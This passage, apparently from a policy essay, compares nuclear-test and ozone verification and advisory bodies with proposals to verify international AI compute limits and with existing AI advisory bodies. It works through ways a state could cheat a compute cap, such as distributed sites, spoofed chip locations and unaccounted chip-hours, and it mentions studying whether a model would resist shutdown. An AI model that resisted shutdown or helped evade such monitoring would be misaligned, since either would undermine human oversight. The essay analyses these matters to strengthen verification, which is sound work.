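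The agency did better in North Korea. In 1992 the government declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Agency chemists dated plutonium samples by their radioactive decay and found signs that North Korea had extracted plutonium several times. American satellite pictures showed two sites where it might have hidden the waste. In February 1993 the agency demanded to see them. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, and in April the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme until the deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

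The agency responded to Iraq with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state accepts separately. Under the protocol, the state declares much more, including uranium mines, research without nuclear material and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit at a day's notice, or two hours' notice if they are already on the site, and can take swabs to detect traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have the protocol in force. It does not solve the enforcement problem seen in North Korea, where inspectors caught the violation but the great powers did not agree on a response.

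An AI agency that only counted chips in declared data centres would repeat the mistake nuclear inspectors made in Iraq, where they checked only declared sites. The agency would also need to track chips from the factory and use outside evidence, such as satellite images and tips. Any case against the United States or China would go to the UN Security Council, where both have a veto.

### The Geneva experts of 1958

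Nuclear test bans are a closer precedent for AI in one respect, because rival governments had to invent a way to check compliance before they could agree on a ban. President Eisenhower wanted scientists to find out first whether anyone could monitor one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political matter, then gave way. The two governments never settled what the scientists' talks were for. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that Soviet officials expected the scientists to work out the details of a treaty that was bound to follow, while the Americans expected them to decide whether a treaty was possible.

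The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958 with scientists from eight countries. Scoville writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that it was in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West. The scientists soon agreed that they could detect tests in the air and the sea. To detect deep underground tests, they had only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. Their only data came from one American explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test.

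They had one accepted way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground first moves up at every distant station. In an earthquake it first moves down at some of them. Several stations therefore had to pick out the very start of a faint signal, and each delegation had its own idea of how many that would take:

- The Soviet scientists proposed 100 to 110 control posts.
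- Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton events would take about 650 stations.
- William Penney, who led the British team, proposed 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more.

After seven weeks the experts recommended a system based on Penney's. N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* put the total at 170 to 180 posts. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, the experts also admitted that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look just like five-kiloton tests, so someone would have to visit the site. The Western scientists wanted every suspicious event inspected, while the Soviet scientists wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member. The conference did not settle the question.

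### How new data split the scientists

That October the United States set off more underground explosions. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records James Fisk, who had led the American experts, explaining that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's. In January 1959 American negotiators told the Soviet side that, based on these data, Penney's network would reach 90% only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, raised the estimate of how many earthquakes a year would resemble a five-kiloton test to between 700 and 3,000.

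Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, worked out how to cheat. A bomb in a large enough underground cavity would shake the surrounding rock much less, perhaps by a factor of 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion could look like one kiloton. Soviet scientists were outraged that the Americans had spent time on this. The theory was sound but difficult to carry out. By 1965 the United States had spent more than $3.2 million on plans for a small test in such a cavity and had not started digging it.

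The experts met again in late 1959, and Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. The two sides could not agree on how an explosion's yield in kilotons, *Y*, relates to its seismic magnitude, *M*:

| | Formula | Magnitude at 1 kt | Magnitude at 20 kt | Earthquakes a year above a 1 kt test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
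| American | *M* = 3.65 + log *Y* | 3.65 | 4.95 | 25,000 |
| Soviet | *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y* | 4.2 | 5.07 | 3,000 |

The formulas nearly agree on large explosions but differ by about half a magnitude on small ones, which gave the American monitor eight times as many earthquakes to sort through. The difference came mostly from which data each side used. The Soviet scientists left out the smaller explosions and all stations between 1,100 and 2,500 km away, where seismic waves are weak, while the Americans insisted on using all the data.

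Barth found no sign in the records that either group argued in bad faith. American officials had not told their scientists to disagree, and Hans Bethe, who strongly supported a test ban, defended the cavity theory even though it hurt the ban's chances. There was so little data that scientists could honestly favor the interpretation that fit their existing fears.

Romney's figures proved far too pessimistic. He had expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that could be mistaken for nuclear tests, but by the early 1970s seismologists knew the number was about zero. American suspicion of Soviet intentions did have some basis, though. The Soviet Union ended a three-year pause in testing in 1961, and it had clearly been preparing the new tests while the talks went on.

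### Seven inspections or three

The diplomats responded to the scientists' uncertainty by arguing over a quota of inspections. In 1961 the United States wanted 20 a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union offered three. After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy asked for eight to ten. By early 1963 the United States had come down to seven, but Khrushchev would not go above three. The governments were also deadlocked over how many automatic stations to put in the Soviet Union, with the United States wanting seven and the Soviet Union offering three.

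The gap between three and seven inspections a year mattered less than it seemed. By 1962 American research suggested that 10 to 15 sizeable unidentified events would occur in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose there are 12, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose at random and always recognise a test site when they reach it. Seven inspections would have a 58% chance of catching the test, and three would have a 25% chance. But weapons designers usually need several tests. If they held one a year for three years, the chance of catching at least one would be 93% with seven inspections a year and 58% with three. Many governments would hesitate to cheat at either level of risk.

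But Khrushchev saw inspectors as spies, and Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve any treaty. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a full ban even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections. In July 1963 the negotiators agreed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground and required no inspections. Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground testing to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. The ban reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons.

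The 1958 network was never built, but the dispute led the United States to increase its funding for seismology more than thirtyfold and set up about 125 standard stations around the world. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor nuclear tests as well as the US government had wanted in 1963, but governments did not conclude a comprehensive test ban until 1996.

### Twenty years of rehearsal

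Much of the credit for that treaty's monitoring system belongs to the Group of Scientific Experts, which met from 1976 to 1996 under the main disarmament conference in Geneva. After a meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional conferences would never produce a working system. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes their proposal for a permanent group instead. Scientists from both Cold War blocs took part, though for most of those years no test-ban treaty was in sight.

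The group had to specify a network of stations, the links between them and the centres that would analyse their data. It could settle many disagreements by running trials. In its first worldwide trial, in 1984, stations mainly sent short summaries of each signal over the network that weather services used. In the second, in 1991, they exchanged full recordings by satellite, and centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and near Washington analysed them. The third, which began in 1995, tested a prototype of the single data centre that the treaty would need.

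When diplomats negotiated the treaty, they could adopt much of a system that experts from many of their countries had already tested. The system has 170 seismic stations. Dahlman's *A Treaty's Testing Times* lists the rest as 11 stations that listen in the oceans, 60 that detect low-frequency sound in the air and 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles. The treaty also settles the old argument about the veto, since an inspection would need approval from 30 of the 51 members of its executive council.

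That inspection power does not exist yet, because the treaty is not in force. The monitoring stations already work and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that a shortage of money now threatens the monitoring.

### Ways to verify an AI agreement

AI development produces nothing like the seismic waves that reveal an underground nuclear test, so most proposals for verification start with the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed the options for an agreement between states, such as the United States and China, that could cheat on a large scale. They found that most technical methods need years of research, but that access can often substitute for technology, since a government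 that lets inspectors into its data centres needs fewer monitoring devices.

| Method | What it could show | State of readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who holds each AI chip, and where | Feasible, but no international registry exists | Chips that smugglers have already moved |
| Data-centre inspection | That declared chips are present | Ready if the host agrees | Undeclared sites |
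| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Needs better protection against tampering | A stolen key can fake a location |
| Compute accounting | That declared work explains the chips' hours | Needs research and a data centre both sides trust | Unexplained hours |
| Limits on connections | That groups of chips cannot train together | Needs minor changes to existing equipment | Interferes with lawful training |
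| Secure processors beside chips | What a chip is doing, without revealing secrets | Needs prototypes and testing | Physical tampering by a state |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost anything | Ready | People's fear of speaking |

A **chip registry** would record each advanced chip when it leaves the factory and every time it is sold. Finding the chips already in use is harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes watching smugglers and repair shops and running sting operations against private buyers, but acknowledges that stings would probably not work against a state.

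Inspectors would then count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If an operator had secretly removed 5% of the chips, checking 59 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 0.1% were missing, a 95% chance would take about 3,000 checks.

Chips could also report their location. A chip that answers a server within a thousandth of a second cannot be more than 150 km away, because its signal cannot travel faster than light. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so someone who extracted the key could leave a cheap device near the server to answer in the chip's place.

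To monitor a large training run, inspectors would compare the hours a data centre's chips were available with the work its operator declared. They would rerun random pieces of that work in a data centre both sides trusted and see whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart also like the idea of slowing the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside communication, but could not easily join thousands of others in training a model.

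**Whistleblowers** could reveal things that no instrument can, such as a hidden data centre or a false declaration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that a data centre depends on many people, including the technicians who maintain the cooling. It argues that some would come forward, because states would sign such an agreement only if many people already feared AI. That is too optimistic for a closed state. The Soviet germ-weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet the West learned its scale only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. A good whistleblower programme would at least promise witnesses asylum and an income.

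### How many chips a forbidden run would need

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and a cheat wants to finish one in 100 days. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but, as is typical, manages only 40% of that in practice. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip does

8.64 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations

Dividing 10²⁷ by this gives about 290,000 chips. With cooling, they might draw 400 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station. Such a site would be very hard to hide from satellites or from its power supplier.

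A stricter limit is much harder to check. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed mostly set lower limits than this, and the number of chips falls in proportion:

| Limit, in operations | Who uses or proposes it | Chips for a run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act (for extra duties), PauseAI | 2,900 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 290 |
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil (for regulation) | One chip would need 29 days |

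Governments that want the safest rule may therefore get the one that inspectors can least enforce.

The 10²⁷ limit also gets harder to check over time. If better algorithms halve the operations needed for the same ability every year, then after three years the cheat needs about 36,000 chips instead of 290,000. If the cheat can also wait a year for the result, about 10,000 are enough. The run would by then be legal too, at 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations, unless governments had lowered the limit. Miotti and Wasil would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. The atomic agency never faced this difficulty, because new research cannot make plutonium eight times as explosive.

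Spreading the chips over many sites makes them even harder to detect. The original 290,000 chips would fill 58 sites of 5,000 chips each, and 10,000 chips would fill two. Each site would draw about seven megawatts, like many ordinary data centres. Distance slows the work because the sites must keep exchanging results. If the delays cut the chips' utilisation from 40% to 20%, the cheater would need twice as many chips, but researchers are working to reduce that loss for lawful reasons. This is why Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, and think inspectors may have to watch even fairly small sites.

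Compute accounting has the same trouble with scale as plutonium accounting. A company with a million of these chips has 2.4 billion chip-hours available in 100 days. If inspectors cannot account for 1% of those hours, the missing time is enough for a run of about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A run of that size is above a limit of 10²⁵ operations but far below a limit of 10²⁷.

### What rivals' scientists could study first

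Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four areas of joint work and judged verification methods and shared protocols less risky than shared infrastructure or tests of dangerous abilities. Verification usually confirms something the developer already knows, such as how much compute a run used, so research on it need not make anyone's models more capable. Each government is also more likely to trust a method its own scientists helped design.

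The nuclear scientists made most progress on questions they could settle by experiment. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials later said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. The dispute arose partly because, owing to geology, an explosion of a given size produced a larger seismic magnitude at the main Soviet test site than in Nevada. Richards and Zavales give later formulas relating magnitude (*M*) to yield in kilotons (*Y*), *M* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* for Nevada and *M* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* for the Soviet site. Anyone who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test at the 150-kiloton limit would have estimated its yield at about 470 kilotons. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. Both ratified the treaty two years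 later.

American and Chinese scientists could begin with similar experiments on AI, roughly in this order:

1. **Counting and sealing chips.** In a mock data centre full of old chips, one team tries to remove or swap some of them and the other tries to notice. The result would show how many inspectors and cameras a real site needs.
2. **Checking declared work.** Each team runs several jobs, including a concealed training run, and the other tries to find it from power use, saved records and partial reruns. Repeated trials would give an error rate, which negotiators need before they can choose a limit.
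3. **Slowing connections.** The teams measure how slow the links between groups of chips must be to make joint training impractical, and repeat the work as methods improve.
4. **Agreeing on what to report.** They write a common definition of a training run and a standard way to count its operations, including later stages of training.

Before any trial, both teams should write down which data they will use and which results would change their minds. The scientists of 1959 argued about these questions after they had seen the data. Governments, not the scientists, should decide whether a 5% chance of missing a violation is acceptable.

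### Secrecy, spying and delay

The most obvious objection is that inspectors may learn more than they need to. Someone counting chips may also see how a data centre is laid out and how its operator protects it. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory with agreed sensors of limited resolution, and the host could inspect the aircraft first. Inspectors at a data centre could likewise bring only a device that both governments had examined. Using old chips in the trials would protect the newest designs, but might miss weaknesses that only the newest chips have.

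A partner could also build a secret flaw into a shared tool and use it later to fake compliance. Publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws would help, and each country could build its own copy. Hardware is harder to trust than software, since a hidden circuit may not appear in the published design. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in chips sold in China. Chinese officials would be unlikely to welcome an American processor that monitored their chips, and American officials would worry that Chinese engineers who studied it could learn to defeat export controls. Secure processors might become useful, but they are therefore a poor subject for a first project.

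Research on detecting violations also teaches people how to hide them. Latter's cavity theory did this for nuclear testing, and research on training across many sites could do it for AI. But the companies are likely to develop such methods whether or not inspectors study them, and a verification system deserves little confidence if its designers have never tried to beat it. The teams could publish how often they caught a violation and withhold the most effective evasion methods.

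Finally, a government that dislikes limits can delay them indefinitely by supporting more research. Khrushchev suspected that Eisenhower's technical talks were a delaying tactic of this kind, and opponents of a test ban did use each new difficulty to argue against it. The Group of Scientific Experts took twenty years, and AI negotiators probably do not have that long. Governments can avoid some of the delay by starting the chip registry and trial inspections now, since neither has to wait for the research.

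## Judging whether a body has worked

People can judge an inspectorate by the violations it catches or deters. A study body is harder to judge because it produces reports and other people make the decisions, so it can meet every deadline without affecting what they decide.

The absence of a catastrophe is also little evidence that a body has worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and that a body's work halves it. The chance of getting through ten years safely is then 90% without the body and 95% with it, so ten safe years would be likely either way. A better test is whether people with power made different decisions because of the body's findings.

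### Three conditions for influence

The most useful research on this is about the environment. David Cash and colleagues argued in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that science is more likely to affect what people do when it is salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. Each condition has a sign that outsiders can look for:

- **Relevance** (salience) means that potential users think the information bears on a decision they face. The sign is that an official with a decision pending asks for the finding or relies on it in writing.
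- **Credibility** means that users believe the science is sound. The sign is that people who dislike the conclusion still accept the facts. A company might attack a proposed rule as too expensive, for example, without disputing the test results behind it.
- **Perceived fairness** (legitimacy) means that users think the process was fair and took account of their concerns. The sign is that governments with something to lose keep sending experts and comments.

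*Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) introduces nine case studies of how such science affects decisions. It concludes that an assessment needs enough of all three qualities to have influence, and that even this may not suffice. It also treats the qualities as users' judgements, so the same assessment can succeed in one place and fail in another. Global assessments of climate and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries. Some farmers in Zimbabwe used forecasts based on global El Niño research to decide what to plant, while others did not.

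Steps that improve one quality often damage another. For example, giving governments a say over the text may make a report seem fairer to them but less credible to scientists. Clark and colleagues offered their conclusions as propositions for others to test, so doing well on all three qualities is a reason to expect influence but doesn't prove it.

Proof requires tracing particular decisions, and four questions help:

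1. Did the finding come out before the decision-makers had made up their minds?
2. Did they use it, for instance in the text of a law or in a change to a product?
3. What else could explain the decision, such as cost, an election or a disaster?
4. Did the decision reduce the danger?

A citation answers only the second question, because officials also quote reports to support what they had already decided.

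### The ozone agreements

Ozone is the best-known success. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments then acted in steps:

| Year | Evidence at the time | What governments agreed |
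|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Models predicted a gradual loss of ozone | Vienna Convention: joint research and exchange of data, with no limits on CFCs |
| 1987 | A large international assessment, and an Antarctic ozone hole that scientists had not yet explained | Montreal Protocol: halve the use of five CFCs by the late 1990s |
| 1990 | The first panel reports under the protocol confirmed that CFCs and related gases caused the hole | London: end CFC use by 2000 |
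| 1992 | The next reports found losses over populated regions in spring and summer | Copenhagen: end CFC use by 1996 |

The dates are for developed countries. Developing countries had longer, and from 1990 a fund helped to pay their costs.

The protocol was designed so that each set of assessments reaches governments when they have a decision to make and a quick way to make it. Governments must review the limits at least every four years, using expert advice on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost. Three panels provide that advice. A two-thirds vote is enough to tighten the limits on any gas the protocol already covers, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratification.

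This mattered because the first limits were too weak. CFCs last for decades or longer in the atmosphere. Scientists estimated that emissions would have to fall by about 85% just to stop the gases building up, but the 1987 text required a cut of only 50%.

The danger has since declined. At its worst, the Antarctic hole of 2025 was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. One year's hole depends partly on the weather, but the long-term trend is also towards recovery. According to research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), full recovery could be delayed by up to a decade, partly because of growing emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials. The protocol largely exempts that use. The panels' latest scientific report is NOAA's *Scientific Assessment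 of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

### How much credit the science deserves

Without science there would have been no ozone treaty, because nobody can see or smell a CFC molecule destroying ozone. The timing of DuPont's change of mind also suggests that scientific assessments mattered. On 4 March 1988 the company, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, refused three US senators' request to stop making them. Eleven days later an international group of scientists reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

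But DuPont also had commercial reasons. It had restarted research on substitutes in 1986 and could expect to sell them once a treaty had removed cheaper CFCs from the market. Only a few dozen companies made CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. The protocol also restricted trade with non-members, which gave countries a reason to join.

The costs and benefits were also unusually favourable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites American government estimates that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. The estimated benefit was still about $1.4 trillion if no other country acted, so on those figures the United States, the largest producer of CFCs, did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

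The order of events suggests that the panels did more than record a change driven by cheap substitutes. In 1987 many uses of CFCs had no proven replacement, and some replacements turned out to be cheap only after the limits had forced companies to look for them. Electronics firms, for example, had used a CFC to clean circuit boards and found that they could use water or skip the cleaning. The technology panel included engineers from such firms, who told governments what was feasible and took ideas back to their own industries. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives this technical advice much of the credit for the rapid tightening of the limits.

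Scientists identified the danger and showed how large the cuts had to be. The low cost of making those cuts and the trade rules largely explain why nearly everyone complied. Each part depended on the others, so nobody can sensibly divide the credit into percentages. An atmospheric panel would probably have achieved much less without an affordable remedy to point to.

### Why climate went differently

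The climate panel has had much the same scientific role as the ozone panels, for about as long, and it built agreement on the facts. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990, when the panel first reported, to more than 37 billion in 2024.

Its reports did affect decisions. In 2018 the panel found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by around 2050. Britain's official climate advisers used that finding when they recommended a net-zero target for 2050, and Parliament made the target law in June 2019. The answer to the first two questions is therefore clearly yes. The third is harder to answer because protests and a departing prime minister's wish for a legacy also helped bring about the target.

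Elsewhere the obstacle was economic rather than scientific. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or set no limits for developing countries. More research in atmospheric physics could not have answered that objection. Fossil fuels powered most of the world's economy, millions of businesses burned them, and for decades the alternatives cost more.

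Governments are now disputing whether all three parts of the climate panel's next assessment should be ready for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement. France's climate envoy said some countries were pressing for delay (*UN fails to agree on climate science report*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Those countries have a case. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) points out that the panel chose its authors only in August 2025, and argues that rushing them to suit a political meeting could itself politicise the science.

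Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that, after six failed meetings in a row, governments agreed a budget for 2027 on 4 December but postponed talks on the AR7 timetable until March. The dispute is at least weak evidence that the IPCC's reports matter, since governments would have little reason to argue over the date of a report they expected everyone to ignore.

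### What the comparison can show about causes

The climate case shows that governments may do too little even when the facts are agreed. The assessments may still have helped, because emissions might have risen faster without them. The ozone case cannot show that a good panel causes a good treaty. The two problems differ in cost, number of polluters and strength of opposition, so simply comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the science.

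Cases where fewer things changed are more informative, and the studies that Clark and colleagues introduced include several. Assessments of acid rain gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe mainly because the politics changed, while the assessments stayed much the same. A 1985 climate change assessment at Villach, Austria, put the subject on the international agenda after earlier ones had failed to, partly because of its content and partly because of the political moment. By contrast, Polish and Bulgarian officials and companies responded differently to assessments for the EU and the World Bank, which one study attributed to how the assessors had worked, from collecting the data to writing the final report. Good design can therefore matter, but a body may have to wait years for a government willing to listen.

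AI has features of both problems. A few companies make frontier models, as a few made CFCs, and even fewer supply the chips. But chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs, while a laboratory that gave up training its next model would have nothing similar to sell, and its government might lose a military advantage. An AI panel could help by copying the ozone panels' technical work and showing companies which safeguards are cheap and effective, since a warning is easier to act on when it comes with a remedy.

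### Scoring the bodies that exist

The **UN Scientific Panel** has a guaranteed audience because its co-chairs present its findings at every Global Dialogue. eTrade for all reported that delegates in Geneva discussed those findings. According to a United Nations transcript, one speaker quoted the panel's view that closing the gaps needs "sustained investments in member state capacity". This counts as use of the panel's work, although most governments already supported the point.

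The Dialogue's first co-chairs later listed four areas of emerging agreement, reproduced in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The list omits catastrophic risk, even though the panel had warned of it days before the meeting. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 60 ministers, but attendance is a poor guide to influence here because ministers can attend a meeting without changing their policies.

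Press coverage since July shows no law, treaty or budget that a government has attributed to the panel, but five months is a short time. A better test will be the "common understandings" about priorities that the next co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have to get governments to agree on before the September 2027 review, as the Center on International Cooperation explains. If that text includes even one of the panel's findings on loss of control, the panel will have influenced an agreement between governments.

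The influence of the **International AI Safety Report** is easier to trace. Singapore's 2025 list of research priorities openly builds on it. Voluntary Chinese frameworks for managing AI risk use similar risk categories, though the resemblance does not prove that the report was their source. In California, experts whom the governor had asked for advice on frontier models cited it among many other sources in June 2025, and legislators drew on the experts' work for the state's frontier AI law that September. The law might well have passed without the report, since California had nearly adopted a stricter one the year before. The report also popularised the phrase "evidence dilemma", which the UN Scientific Panel then adopted. However, TIME reported in February 2026 that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second.

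The **network of AI security institutes** mainly serves its own members, who use its joint exercises to improve their tests. Decisions are easier to trace to individual institutes than to the network. In 2025 the American institute found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. British testers reported weaknesses in the same product's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened those safeguards. These decisions were small, but their cause is unusually clear because OpenAI was responding to particular findings.

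Andy Burnham published the British institute's letter alongside the Manchester Compact proposal, but the letter is weaker evidence of the institute's influence than it looks, because he had already offered in September to broker a global agreement. The letter may have strengthened his argument or changed the details, but it cannot have given him the idea.

| Body | Relevance | Credibility | Perceived fairness | Decisions that drew on it |
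|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | Medium: a fixed place at the Dialogue, but no say on military AI | Medium: expert members, whose interests remain unpublished | High among most states, low in Washington | None that a government has publicly attributed to it |
| International AI Safety Report | Medium: wide-ranging, but the summits it serves have moved to other subjects | High: over 100 experts with control of the text | Medium: advisers from 29 countries, but Britain runs it and the United States has stepped back | Singapore's research priorities, and advice behind California's law |
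| Network of institutes | High for testers, low for most other officials | High on methods, but access depends on companies | Low outside its membership, which excludes China | Members' shared test methods; fixes to products came from single institutes |

The ratings are judgements, and a Chinese official would probably give different ones. No body scores well on all three conditions. The institutes affect companies most directly but have the narrowest membership, while the UN panel has the widest membership but the least visible effect. None of the decisions in the table limits how powerful a model anyone may train.

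### Whether study bodies help governments to delay

Critics argue that a panel lets a government appear to act while it does nothing. This happened in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration answered calls to cut acid rain by asking for more research. A federal programme spent about ten years and more than $500 million on that research. Congress passed the necessary limits in 1990, before the programme published its final assessment.

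Supporters can point to the ozone convention of 1985, which required only research and cooperation. It gave governments a place to negotiate, and they agreed on limits thirty months later. They might have taken longer without it. A government that opposes limits can also find other excuses, so abolishing a panel would not necessarily make it act.

António Guterres tried to head off the problem when he launched the UN panel's report in July, telling governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). A date is harder to ignore than a speech, so governments could agree to begin a modest measure, such as incident reporting, on a set day whatever the next assessment finds, and use the assessment to tighten or relax it. The Montreal Protocol worked much like this, since its first cuts did not depend on the panels' later reports. The critics are right about any minister who instead keeps using the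 next report as a reason to put off a decision.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

AI is already hurting people. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described sexual deepfakes that mostly harm women and children, and deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced users' false beliefs. A body that studied only extinction would do little for these victims, and could draw money, experts and ministerial attention away from them.

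Concern about existential risk does not seem to distract the public from AI's present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. Because the experiments measured public opinion, they do not show how an agency with 20 staff would divide their time between the two.

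The UN has so far neglected catastrophic risk more than present harms. The Dialogue's points of agreement include children's rights and unequal access, but not catastrophe. Critics who say present harms are neglected have a better case against the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose only thematic brief to date is about loss of control. But in that brief the panel reviewed options from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, some of which would help with both kinds of harm. A duty to report incidents, for example, could cover a chatbot that encourages suicide as well as an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers.

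Some work cannot address both catastrophic risk and present harms. Studying whether a model would resist shutdown, for example, does not help someone whose face appears in a deepfake. A separate body with its own budget is a fairer home for such work than a general panel that favours one subject without saying so. The ozone panels dealt with a single problem, and they were not faulted for leaving river pollution to others.
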